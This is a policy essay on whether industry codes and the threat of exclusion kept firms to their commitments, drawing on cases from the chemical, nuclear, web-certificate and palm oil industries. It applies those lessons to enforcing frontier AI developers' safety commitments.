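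A voluntary code can attract a different kind of firm if the firm's customers care about the code. Nash describes Encouraging Environmental Excellence, a code that members of the American textile makers' trade association could choose whether to adopt. About a third did. They tended to supply companies such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct, and they wanted to stand out from competitors. The chemical makers, by contrast, wanted to improve the reputation of an entire industry, so they had a reason to bring in as many firms as possible.

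### Whether members reduced their pollution

A firm that joins for good reasons may still do less than it promised once it has the benefits of membership. Economists call this moral hazard. King and Lenox tested whether it outweighed the good that Responsible Care might do through peer pressure and shared advice.

They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of toxic emissions reported by American factories. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, counting a pound of arsenic the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

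From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores slightly more slowly than non-members. The comparison accounted for each firm's size, how well known it was, how dirty it had been the year before, and how much of its business was in chemicals. It could still mislead if members differed in ways the data didn't show. For example, members might have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier relative to non-members than they were.

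King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which controls for differences between firms that don't change. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But this method can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did, so the result is weak evidence that membership made no difference.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. In one of King and Lenox's comparisons, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990, but by only about two points among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have led campaigners and others to focus on firms outside it. If so, members were using the programme partly to avoid scrutiny.

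Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed selection more directly. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and looked for reasons a plant might belong to Responsible Care that were unrelated to the plant itself.

Firms join as a whole, so one plant can become a member because of conditions at another. Suppose a company has plants in New Jersey and Louisiana, and local politicians are pressing it to clean up the New Jersey plant. Joining Responsible Care then takes less extra work, because the company has to do some of it anyway. If it joins, the Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. Researchers can compare plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants whose owners had less reason to join, and any difference in pollution is more likely to come from membership.

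This doesn't work for firms with a single plant. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other predictors of membership, including whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began. They had to assume that these predictors affected a plant's pollution only through the programme. That assumption is debatable because firms that joined a lobbying group in the 1980s may have differed from the rest in other ways.

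They found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of average decline. An earlier draft of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee. It found no statistically significant effect on average, with likely values ranging from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. We can therefore be more confident that Responsible Care failed to reduce its members' pollution than that the programme increased it.

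Either result is discouraging for an AI industry body that relies on a code but never expels anyone. The chemical industry had an unusually good public record of each plant's emissions, which outsiders could have used to embarrass the worst members. AI developers publish nothing as precise about their safety work.

### What changed when auditors arrived

In October 2002 the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* reported the industry's reply to this research, that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King cited a federal report as evidence that his work with Lenox helped to bring about reform. If he is right, two academics using public data influenced the industry's programme more than its own threat of expulsion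 did.

The association announced compulsory outside certification in 2002 and launched it in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to let independent auditors inspect their headquarters and a selection of their plants, and they had to renew the certificate every three years. The auditors checked whether a firm had a system for setting goals and measuring progress. They didn't require the firm to reach any particular level of emissions, as Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*.

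In the published version of that paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after certification began with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. New laws or a recession would affect both groups, so the comparison largely removes their effects. They also tried to correct for differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. They found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions.

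Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach to study accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

These results are surprising because the association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, the environmental standard whose members Potoski and Prakash found to comply better with pollution law. But a firm can obey the law without reducing its total emissions, and it can have an excellent management system while setting very low environmental goals. Companies also chose ISO 14001 on its merits, whereas chemical firms had to accept certification to stay in their trade association.

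The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants now undergo outside audits under Responsible Care, and that members have cut their hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. The 6 per cent figure comes from the members' own data, with no comparison group, so it can't show whether the programme caused the reduction.

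### The case for codes without penalties

Besides the shared norms that Potoski and Prakash describe, defenders of voluntary codes point to the practical advice managers can give one another and the embarrassment of falling behind their peers. Responsible Care gave managers many opportunities for both, since the association held thousands of meetings a year.

The best evidence for this view concerns accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, before certification became compulsory. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. They still estimated savings of $180 million a year.

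The two estimates differ so much that the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The higher one assumes that pressure on firms to reduce pollution affected their accidents only by making them more likely to join. But a firm under such pressure might also replace old equipment, which could itself prevent accidents.

The same two researchers found that the same programme reduced accidents but increased pollution. This may be because an explosion can kill a firm's own workers and shut down its plant, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. A firm has good reason to use a colleague's advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. AI developers may likewise welcome help protecting their models from theft, but be less willing to delay a profitable release for the public's sake.

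Evidence that codes change people's values is harder to find. *Voluntary Codes* quotes the Canadian chemical industry, where Responsible Care also operates, calling the programme "an ethic, an attitude, a method of thinking". Managers may well have meant it. But if new values had spread widely among the American members, their pollution would probably have fallen faster than other firms', and it didn't.

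King and Lenox suggest why shared norms might work better for a fishing village than for a trade association. Fishermen who take too many fish soon have fewer to catch. Chemical firms were protecting their common reputation, and pollution hurt them mainly when the public blamed them for it, so they could protect themselves by changing public opinion instead of changing their plants.

A code might also prepare the way for legislation by showing that its requirements are practical. Government rules covered 13 per cent of the activities in the original Responsible Care programme in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002, according to the draft by Vidovic and colleagues. This increase doesn't prove that the code helped. Legislators had their own reasons to act after Bhopal, and *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes avoiding costly government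 intervention as one of the association's stated reasons for creating Responsible Care.

An outsider who served on the programme's Public Advisory Panel for seven years concludes in Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics* that self-regulation can benefit the public and achieve part of what government regulation would. He doesn't think partial success is enough, and notes that the association abolished the panel in 2000 and its successor in 2006.

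### Delisting from the UN Global Compact

Some voluntary programmes remove many members, but for breaches that are easy to prove. Companies that join the United Nations Global Compact promise to follow ten principles on human rights, working conditions, the environment and corruption, and must publish an annual report on their progress. A company that misses a report receives a warning status, and if it keeps failing to report, the Compact removes it from the list of participants.

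The Compact delisted 1,005 companies for this reason between the start of 2008 and 6 October 2009 (Ecotextile News, *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*). More than 13,000 businesses had joined by 2015, but only 8,300 were still active (Larsen, 2015, *The delisting dilemma*). Charities and other organisations also had to report, and in November 2016 the Compact removed more than 2,300 of them, over two fifths of its non-business participants, without publicising it (Rasche, 2016, *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*).

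Few of the companies removed were well known, although Duurzaam Ondernemen's *UN names and shames firms ejected from Global Compact* lists local branches of some that were, including Barclays in Ghana and L'Oréal in Argentina. The Compact's director, Georg Kell, said the removals protected the initiative's integrity.

*Which firms leave multi-stakeholder initiatives?* (Rasche, Gwozdz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 15,853 businesses that had taken part in the United Nations Global Compact between 2000 and 2015. Small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than large or publicly traded ones, and firms were less likely to leave if the Compact had a local network in their country. The published study also found that early joiners were less likely to leave than late ones. That result is uncertain because a 2018 version, *A Resource Dependence Perspective on Delistings from the United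 Nations Global Compact*, reported the opposite from the same number of firms.

Knudsen (2011), in *Company Delistings from the UN Global Compact*, found that a smaller share of firms were delisted in countries whose companies invested heavily abroad. Companies with foreign customers and partners may benefit more from a United Nations label and so have more reason to keep reporting.

It is unclear whether delisting harmed companies much. A small firm whose customers had never heard of the Compact probably lost very little. A firm that had lost interest could stop reporting and wait for removal, in which case delisting was closer to a resignation than a punishment. A large company might be more embarrassed, but it could avoid delisting by assigning someone to write the report.

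The Compact can remove so many participants because its staff only have to check whether a report has arrived. They don't have to prove misconduct or persuade a company's competitors to vote against it, and losing one firm among thousands matters little. But a company that mistreats its workers can stay in by filing on time, and the Compact may remove a well-run firm that has too few staff to do the paperwork.

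An AI industry body could apply a similar rule to promises with a clear deadline, such as the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework, but a developer could comply by publishing a weak one.

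## Exclusion that cost firms insurance, customers or market access

Exclusion has badly hurt firms in some industries. Browser makers destroyed the main product of several companies when they stopped trusting those companies, and a palm oil producer lost many of its largest customers after an industry body suspended its certificates. American nuclear operators face a similar threat because they must belong to an industry body to buy insurance from the industry's own insurer. Even so, that body has relied heavily on a federal regulator to make its members listen.

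### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a minor cooling fault. American public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Companies that had nothing to do with the accident suffered too. In December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its directors later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, that many people in the industry had decided that spring that they needed a way to help one another focus on safety.

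Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one operator's accident could ruin the rest. But operators can also protect their shared reputation by keeping bad news quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites this as an example of the industry policing itself, though the settlement helped the industry's image more than it improved safety.

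INPO inspects its members' plants, collects good practices and rates each plant. In the 1980s the lowest rating was 5. INPO shares the ratings privately with members' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it. Trout describes this kind of peer pressure as INPO's main tool.

INPO membership also affects a company's access to insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers, sells policies only to INPO members, and INPO's inspections affect their premiums. An expelled operator would have to find other cover for a plant worth billions of dollars, because the NRC requires reactor owners to carry property insurance.

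### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of INPO's influence is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the Philadelphia Electric Company ran. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board, and Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) forwarded it to the NRC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and weak supervision |
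| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant its lowest rating, 5 |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the rating to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports of operators sleeping on duty |
| September 1987 | INPO lowers the rating to 5 again |
| 11 January 1988 | Pate writes to the board committee |

INPO staff warned the company's chief executive and chief operating officer about the problems after each inspection, and in April 1986 Pate met the two men privately in Philadelphia. The company responded with a series of improvement programmes, but Pate thought its managers were defensive and were blaming the plant for problems that began at head office.

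INPO's inspectors had correctly identified poor supervision, but nothing in Pate's chronology suggests they caught anyone asleep. The evidence of sleeping came from six General Electric engineers the company had hired in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to the company's managers without success and then went to the NRC, which confirmed in March 1987 that the sleeping was pervasive and that supervisors knew about it (NRC, 1988). Operators presumably behaved better when they expected an inspection, but the engineers worked beside them on every shift.

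Even after the shutdown, the company refused when INPO asked in December 1987 for the records of its internal investigation. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. Three days later an INPO manager went through a seven-inch stack of documents. They included accounts of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and of one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

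In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", blamed the company's senior management, and noted that nobody at head office appeared to have been held to account. INPO also asked the chief executive to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior officials at the NRC. NEIL already required access to INPO's evaluations as a condition of insurance.

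The company told the NRC on 29 January that it accepted full responsibility. It had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear organisation and was looking for another to lead it. Trout, citing Rees, says INPO forced out the company's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The letter suggests a more open disclosure than a leak, since INPO asked the chief executive himself to pass it on.

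### How much INPO depended on the regulator

Peach Bottom kept running for over a year after INPO first gave it the lowest rating. Pate's recommendations in January 1988 did not include expelling the company or cancelling its insurance. INPO's threat of exclusion was perhaps the strongest of any voluntary safety body in the country, but INPO seems not to have used it in its most serious known case.

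The company's losses came from the NRC's order. The shutdown cost it about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Even the whole fine was only half a per cent of that total. The company lost money mainly because it couldn't run the plant, and it needed the NRC's permission to restart. By sending its criticisms to the NRC, INPO could influence how long those losses lasted.

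INPO also gave the NRC a kind of assessment it lacked. Michael King, a senior NRC official, said at a conference in March 2026 that the NRC checks whether plants comply with the rules, while INPO checks whether they are excellent. INPO has sometimes noticed a plant declining before the NRC did. INPO's current president, Robert Willard, said at the same event that a strong, independent regulator "benefits us", according to the transcript in the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026). An operator that ignores INPO's advice knows that the NRC may eventually find the same problem and shut the plant down.

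Trout calls INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation, and American nuclear plants did become much safer and more reliable after 1979. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with similar non-members, as they did for chemical plants.

In March 2026 the NRC voted for a leaner system of oversight that, with other recent and proposed changes, will cut its routine inspection hours by 38 per cent (NRC, *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, who used to work with INPO and thinks highly of it, says that the agency has in a sense delegated some of its authority to INPO (Camacho, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, E&E News, 2026). But many of the companies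 now designing new reactors are start-ups with no history in the industry. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors takes part in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. If the others stay outside and the NRC inspects less, INPO will cover a smaller share of the industry and have less support from the regulator.

### How a browser decides which websites to trust

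When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The website presents a certificate, a small file that links its name to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority has digitally signed the certificate after confirming that whoever requested it controls the site. The browser then checks that the signature traces back to an authority on its maker's list of trusted authorities.

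When the authority isn't on the list, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the website, even if the authority's certificates are technically perfect and its staff check every customer. Website owners buy certificates mainly to prevent this warning, so an authority that the main browsers don't trust has almost nothing to sell them.

Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. Each browser maker keeps its own list of the authorities it trusts and can remove one without asking the other members to vote.

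### DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to create hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but didn't warn the browser makers. Somebody used the Google certificate to spy on people in Iran, and it was discovered in late August, when an Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser saw a warning. The main browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities within days, and it was bankrupt before the end of September.

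Symantec was far larger, and browser makers took much longer to deal with it. In 2015 Google found that Symantec staff had issued test certificates for Google's own sites without permission. In early 2017 an outside researcher found more improper certificates, and Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partner companies that issued certificates in its name. Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated. Many websites used Symantec's certificates, and removing them all at once would have disrupted much of the web, so Google phased them out by October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30 per cent in DigiCert.

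Entrust's case is closest to a broken safety commitment, because nobody had to show that an attacker had exploited its mistakes. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) explains that Entrust's certificates had repeated technical problems since 2020, and that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was dissatisfied with how Entrust handled them. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, unkept promises to improve, and a lack of measurable progress.

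Mozilla announced a similar decision on 31 July, according to PPC Land's *Chrome and Mozilla to distrust Entrust TLS certificates in late 2024* (2024), and Apple followed. The cut-off dates all fell in November 2024. Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, wrote in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) that the company was disappointed by Google's decision, understood what had led to it and was committed to improvement. In early 2025 Entrust sold its public certificate business to another competitor, Sectigo.

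### Why browser makers could act

A browser maker loses little when it removes a certificate authority. The authority pays it no fees, and affected website owners can buy replacement certificates from many other companies. DigiCert, for example, soon advertised help for Entrust customers who wanted to switch. If the browser maker does nothing and criminals exploit a bad certificate, its own users may be robbed or spied on.

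Google also limited the disruption to everyone else, so the penalty fell mostly on Entrust's future sales. Certificates Entrust had issued before the deadline continued to work until they expired, which gave websites months to find a new supplier. Companies could also set Chrome to keep trusting Entrust on their own internal networks.

Other certificate authorities would have found it harder to expel Entrust. Their motives would have been suspect because they would have gained its customers, and they would have worried about precedents and antitrust suits, as AI developers do when judging a rival. A browser maker that decides alone makes no agreement with competitors, although Google isn't entirely neutral because it runs its own certificate authority.

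The threat of exclusion has not kept every certificate authority careful. Entrust spent years failing to fix its problems even though it had seen what happened to Symantec. Its managers may have expected the browser makers to keep accepting apologies, as they had for some time.

### The suspension of IOI

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) certifies palm oil produced under its environmental and social rules. Its members include growers, traders, food manufacturers, retailers, banks and campaign groups. IOI, a large Malaysian producer, had promised to follow the rules on its plantations.

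On 3 April 2015 Aidenvironment, a research and consulting organisation, filed a complaint alleging that three IOI subsidiaries in Indonesia had, among other things, illegally cleared rainforest and planted on peatland. Outsiders can easily see cleared forest, unlike a skipped safety test. After a long exchange with both sides, a complaints panel found that IOI had broken the principles on obeying the law and on developing new plantations responsibly (RSPO, 2016). The panel recommended suspending IOI's certificates, and the RSPO's board agreed in March 2016, almost a year after the complaint.

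IOI remained a member but could no longer sell its newly produced oil as certified. The RSPO tried to limit the damage to IOI's customers. Oil that IOI had already produced kept its certified status, according to the RSPO's *Suspension of IOI Group’s Certification* (2016). IOI could also apply for a trader's licence, which would have let it fulfil its contracts by buying certified crude oil from one competitor and paying another to refine it.

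RepRisk, a company that tracks firms' environmental and social risks, lists Unilever, Nestlé, Mars, Kellogg, Hershey's, Procter & Gamble, Colgate-Palmolive and Johnson & Johnson among the many customers that announced they would stop trading with IOI. Most buyers cited their own purchasing policies, which IOI no longer met because of the suspension (Foodservice Footprint, *Opening shots in a palm oil war*). The credit rating agency Moody's also began to review IOI for a possible downgrade, partly because of the lost customers (FoodNavigator, *IOI drops legal action against RSPO*).

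Kellogg began removing its IOI-affiliated supplier in January 2016, before the decision, because the supplier was at risk of suspension, according to Sustainable Brands' *Unilever, Kellogg, Mars Drop Major Palm Oil Supplier*. An industry body can therefore do some harm to a member just by investigating it, if the member's customers are paying attention.

In May IOI sued the RSPO in Zurich, arguing that the suspension was disproportionate. Mondelēz, another large food company, publicly urged IOI to drop the case, and campaigners called for a boycott. IOI withdrew the lawsuit in June and said it would adopt a stricter certification standard the RSPO was introducing (The Sun, *Palm plantations shaken by the green body they helped create*). The RSPO survived because IOI's customers sided with it, whereas the Global Alliance for Responsible Media closed two days after X sued.

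### Whether IOI's conduct improved

The RSPO lifted the suspension on 8 August 2016, about four months after it began. IOI had submitted an action plan, and the RSPO was satisfied that the company had met the panel's conditions. The RSPO's *Update on the status of IOI Group's certification* (2016) adds that independent experts would check the plantations and inspect them again after a year, and that the board could suspend IOI again if the experts found serious failures.

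Campaigners thought the RSPO had acted too soon. Three days before the reinstatement took effect, Greenpeace's *Update for palm oil buyers and customers* (2016) said that IOI had not resolved the original complaint or published a credible policy against deforestation. In Eco-Business' *Green groups slam RSPO restoration of IOI’s certification*, a Greenpeace campaigner said the RSPO seemed more concerned with winning back IOI's customers than with its own standards. The RSPO, however, cited a joint statement in which IOI and Aidenvironment confirmed progress.

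Some buyers were also unconvinced. Chow (2016) reported in *Palm oil buyers hold off mending ties with Malaysia plantation giant* that Nestlé and Kellogg were still holding off on restoring ties with IOI a week after the reinstatement. Their delay extended the penalty beyond what the RSPO had intended and gave IOI a reason to do more than the panel required.

IOI clearly changed its promises because of the suspension. It is less certain that IOI changed what happened on its plantations, since the RSPO restored its certificates based on a plan and four months' work. RepRisk notes that this was IOI's second suspension in five years, so the first evidently hadn't kept the company compliant for long.

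### What the cases have in common

Exclusion, or the prospect of it, was expensive in all three industries because a firm outside the offender's control required good standing. They differ more in who found the breach and in what the government did:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Certificate authorities | Palm oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer, insurer or gatekeeper requires good standing | Yes, NEIL | Yes, browser makers | Yes, large food companies | None apparent |
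| Somebody outside the firm can find a breach | Yes, inspectors and contractors | Yes, researchers and browser makers | Yes, campaigners | Partly, through embedded evaluators |
| Whoever imposes the penalty gains by doing so | Partly | Yes | Partly | Probably not, if rivals decide |
| A regulator can stop the business | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Partly, in the European Union |

Exclusion could work without a regulator. Google ruined Entrust's certificate business and food companies dropped IOI, both without a government's help. INPO needed the NRC because INPO was unwilling to use its own strongest penalty. An AI body would probably need a regulator for the same reason, unless a buyer or gatekeeper was willing to exclude developers itself.

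### Who could require AI developers to belong

Large customers are the simplest candidates for enforcing a suspension. A government department or bank could refuse to buy models from a developer that an industry body had suspended, as Unilever refused to buy palm oil from IOI. But Unilever could buy from other producers, while a bank that has built its software around one developer's model may find it expensive to switch. Customers would be more likely to act if the body gave them several months' notice, as Google did for websites with Entrust certificates.

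Cloud companies resemble browser makers more closely. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other developers' models through their cloud services, and each could decide alone to stop offering a model whose developer had broken a safety commitment. But Google and Microsoft also build competing models, and all three have invested in leading developers. Amazon, for example, would lose money if it removed Anthropic's models. A developer could also keep selling directly to its customers, whereas a certificate authority depends on browsers to accept its certificates.

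Insurers could influence AI developers as NEIL influences nuclear operators, if developers needed insurance. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, lists several firms that insure against AI failures, including Chubb and Munich Re, but says their products cover only small and medium-sized accidents. The richest developers could pay for such losses themselves. They would care much more about losing catastrophe insurance, particularly if the law required them to have it.

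Trout therefore proposes that governments make the leading developers buy insurance for catastrophic risks, ideally from a single mutual they would own together. A "pure captive", an insurer that a company sets up to cover only itself, would not satisfy the requirement. Trout doesn't expect such a mutual to form without a mandate.

### Giving competitors a reason to act

Members of a mutual share the cost of accidents, which changes what they gain from disciplining one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that six developers contribute equally to a mutual and that a serious accident would cost it $12 billion. One member becomes careless, and its chance of causing such an accident in a given year rises from 1 per cent to 3 per cent.

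The mutual's expected losses rise by 2 per cent of $12 billion, or $240 million a year, which is $40 million for each of its six members. The five careful members now have a good reason to send inspectors and to threaten the careless one with expulsion. But the careless member pays only $40 million of the $240 million in expected losses it has created. Without the mutual, it would have borne the full amount, provided it had enough money to pay for the accident.

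This is another case of moral hazard. To correct it, the mutual would have to notice the change and raise the careless member's premium by the full $240 million. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's inspections and premiums reduce risk by more than the cover increases it. Trout expects mutuals to be better at this than ordinary insurers. Three Mile Island melted down even though an ordinary insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, already covered nuclear operators for harm to outsiders. As Trout acknowledges, nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without that insurance.

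The nuclear operators also had the advantage that most American electricity companies in the 1980s were local monopolies, so an operator in Pennsylvania could share its best methods with one in California without losing customers. AI developers sell similar products to the same people. A developer that inspected a competitor might learn its secrets, and would profit if the industry body delayed the competitor's next model. Other developers would therefore have reason to suspect the inspecting developer's criticisms even when they were correct.

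An industry body could get around some of this by using outside inspectors, and METR's staff already have extensive access to Anthropic. NEIL, for example, didn't have to inspect Peach Bottom itself, because it required the company to have INPO send NEIL the reports. An AI body could likewise require members to have their evaluators send it any finding about a broken commitment. Members would have to agree to this when they joined, since a developer that has just broken its word is unlikely to volunteer the evidence.

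### A regulator that can stop a model

American nuclear operators need a federal licence to run a reactor, but American law doesn't require AI developers to have a licence. A letter like Pate's from an American AI industry body therefore wouldn't have the same effect, whoever received it. The body could complain to the Federal Trade Commission if a developer had misled the public, but that agency doesn't approve models before release.

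The European Union comes closer to the nuclear industry's arrangement because, under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that ignored an industry body's warnings might face a Commission investigation into the same problem. But the Commission would have to be willing to use this power against a popular American product, and the developer could still sell the model elsewhere.

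### Should AI firms copy the nuclear industry?

Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies extreme events at the University of Bath, argued for the nuclear model in a 2026 Live Science article. He thinks AI firms, like nuclear operators, depend on one another's safety because a disaster at one could turn the public against them all. He wants them to evaluate one another's models before release, share safety information securely, agree on limits for certain capabilities and let independent auditors check compliance. Governments would stay in the background and enforce the arrangement.

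In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout attributes the nuclear industry's success to peer pressure, the fragile public trust that operators shared, and a constant threat of government action. He thinks policymakers could stress the same features in AI. He sees the Frontier Model Forum as the beginnings of an INPO but says it is still very far from being one.

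The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill made a similar argument about offshore drilling, observing that an industry's reputation ultimately depends on its worst members (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). But the commission wanted the oil industry's self-policing to supplement government enforcement, and it also recommended major reforms of the regulator. Without government oversight, the planned Standards Authority would copy only the self-policing part of this model.

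Bhardwaj concedes that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms, that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a model's weights, and that companies could use safety as public relations or as an excuse to form a cartel. He answers that private regulation works only within a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority. That condition is sensible, but INPO has been rather secretive. It keeps its ratings confidential, and Willard admitted in 2026 that it had not been very transparent even with the NRC 13 years earlier. Nuclear managers may have spoken more freely to INPO because of this secrecy, but an equally secretive AI body would find it hard to persuade the public that it wasn't a cartel.

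Other critics say the nuclear comparison fails because AI lacks centralised control, clear physical limits and single catastrophic events. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) replies that this criticism applies to nuclear weapons, and that civilian power plants are a better comparison. The reply is only partly convincing, because a power plant stays in one place and its owner can shut it down, but a developer can't recall model weights it has published. If an industry body found a breach after the weights were published, excluding the developer would not contain the model.

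American nuclear operators had a financial reason to watch one another from 1975, when Congress decided that they would all contribute if an accident exceeded the responsible operator's insurance. But they would pay only after an accident, and they didn't set up INPO until one had happened in 1979. AI developers might similarly wait for a disaster before giving an industry body real power over them. Trout argues that governments should step in earlier, but an insurer would then have to set premiums for catastrophes that have never occurred. Developers might also expect the government to rescue them after a disaster if it considered them vital to the economy or national security, and they would then have less to fear from losing their insurance.

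## How loss of reputation affects firms and states

Browser makers ended Entrust's certificate business with a formal decision, but a firm can also lose money without being excluded. Once people learn of its misconduct, customers may leave, lenders may charge more and suppliers may insist on stricter terms. If this reputational sanction is large enough, it could hold an AI developer to its safety commitments even if its industry body never expels anyone. Economists have tried to measure such losses for hundreds of companies. Political scientists have asked whether governments also suffer when they break promises, although governments, unlike firms, can't go out of business.

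### How economists measure a reputational loss

Most studies start from the share price, which reflects what investors expect a company to earn in future. If news of misconduct makes them expect fewer customers or dearer loans, the price falls at once. But investors also expect the company to pay fines and compensation, which would lower the price even if nobody thought worse of it. Researchers therefore subtract these costs and treat the remainder as the reputational loss:

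reputational loss = fall in market value − fines − compensation and other direct costs

Suppose a company is worth $50 billion when a newspaper reveals that it knowingly sold a faulty product. Its shares fall by 5 per cent that day. The stock market falls by 1 per cent, and the company's shares normally move in line with the market, so the news accounts for the other 4 per cent, or $2 billion. The company pays a fine of $300 million, gives customers $500 million in compensation and spends $200 million on repairs. These costs total $1 billion, and the remaining $1 billion is the reputational loss.

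In a case of accounting fraud, researchers also have to subtract the amount by which the false accounts had raised the company's value. If that amount was $400 million, investors would have marked the shares down by $400 million as soon as they saw the true figures, even if they still trusted the managers. The reputational loss would then be $600 million.

The main weakness of this method is that it attributes to reputation any other loss researchers forget to subtract. For example, a company that stops cheating loses the profits it made by cheating, and investors may at first expect a larger fine than the company ends up paying. News of misconduct also tends to leak out over months, so it can be hard to decide which day's fall in share price to measure.

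### Accounting fraud

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 cases of financial misrepresentation that American federal authorities brought against companies between 1978 and 2002. The 384 companies with the necessary share price and accounting data lost an average of 38 per cent of their market value, and $152.5 billion in total, on the days when news about their cases came out.

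Karpoff and colleagues attribute $101.5 billion of the $152.5 billion loss, about two thirds, to lost reputation. That is roughly seven and a half times the $13.6 billion explained by fines and shareholder lawsuits. The correction of inflated share prices explained the other $37.4 billion. Regulators fined just 47 of the 585 companies, so counting only fines would make fraud appear almost unpunished.

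Besides damaged trust, the estimate includes the time managers spent on investigations and the cost of new financial controls. But it leaves out much of the loss in the worst cases. Of the 384 companies, 190 failed or left the stock exchange before the authorities closed their cases, so their later losses don't appear in the share prices.

Share prices fell by an average of 25 per cent in one day at the first public sign of trouble, such as a company's admission that its accounts were wrong. They fell by about 10 per cent when the authorities first announced a case, and by about 5 per cent at the announcement that settled it. The three averages come from different sets of companies, because many had stopped trading by the later stages. Still, an industry body that expels a member a year after a scandal probably won't add much to the member's reputational loss unless its investigation has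 found something new.

### Harm to customers and harm to third parties

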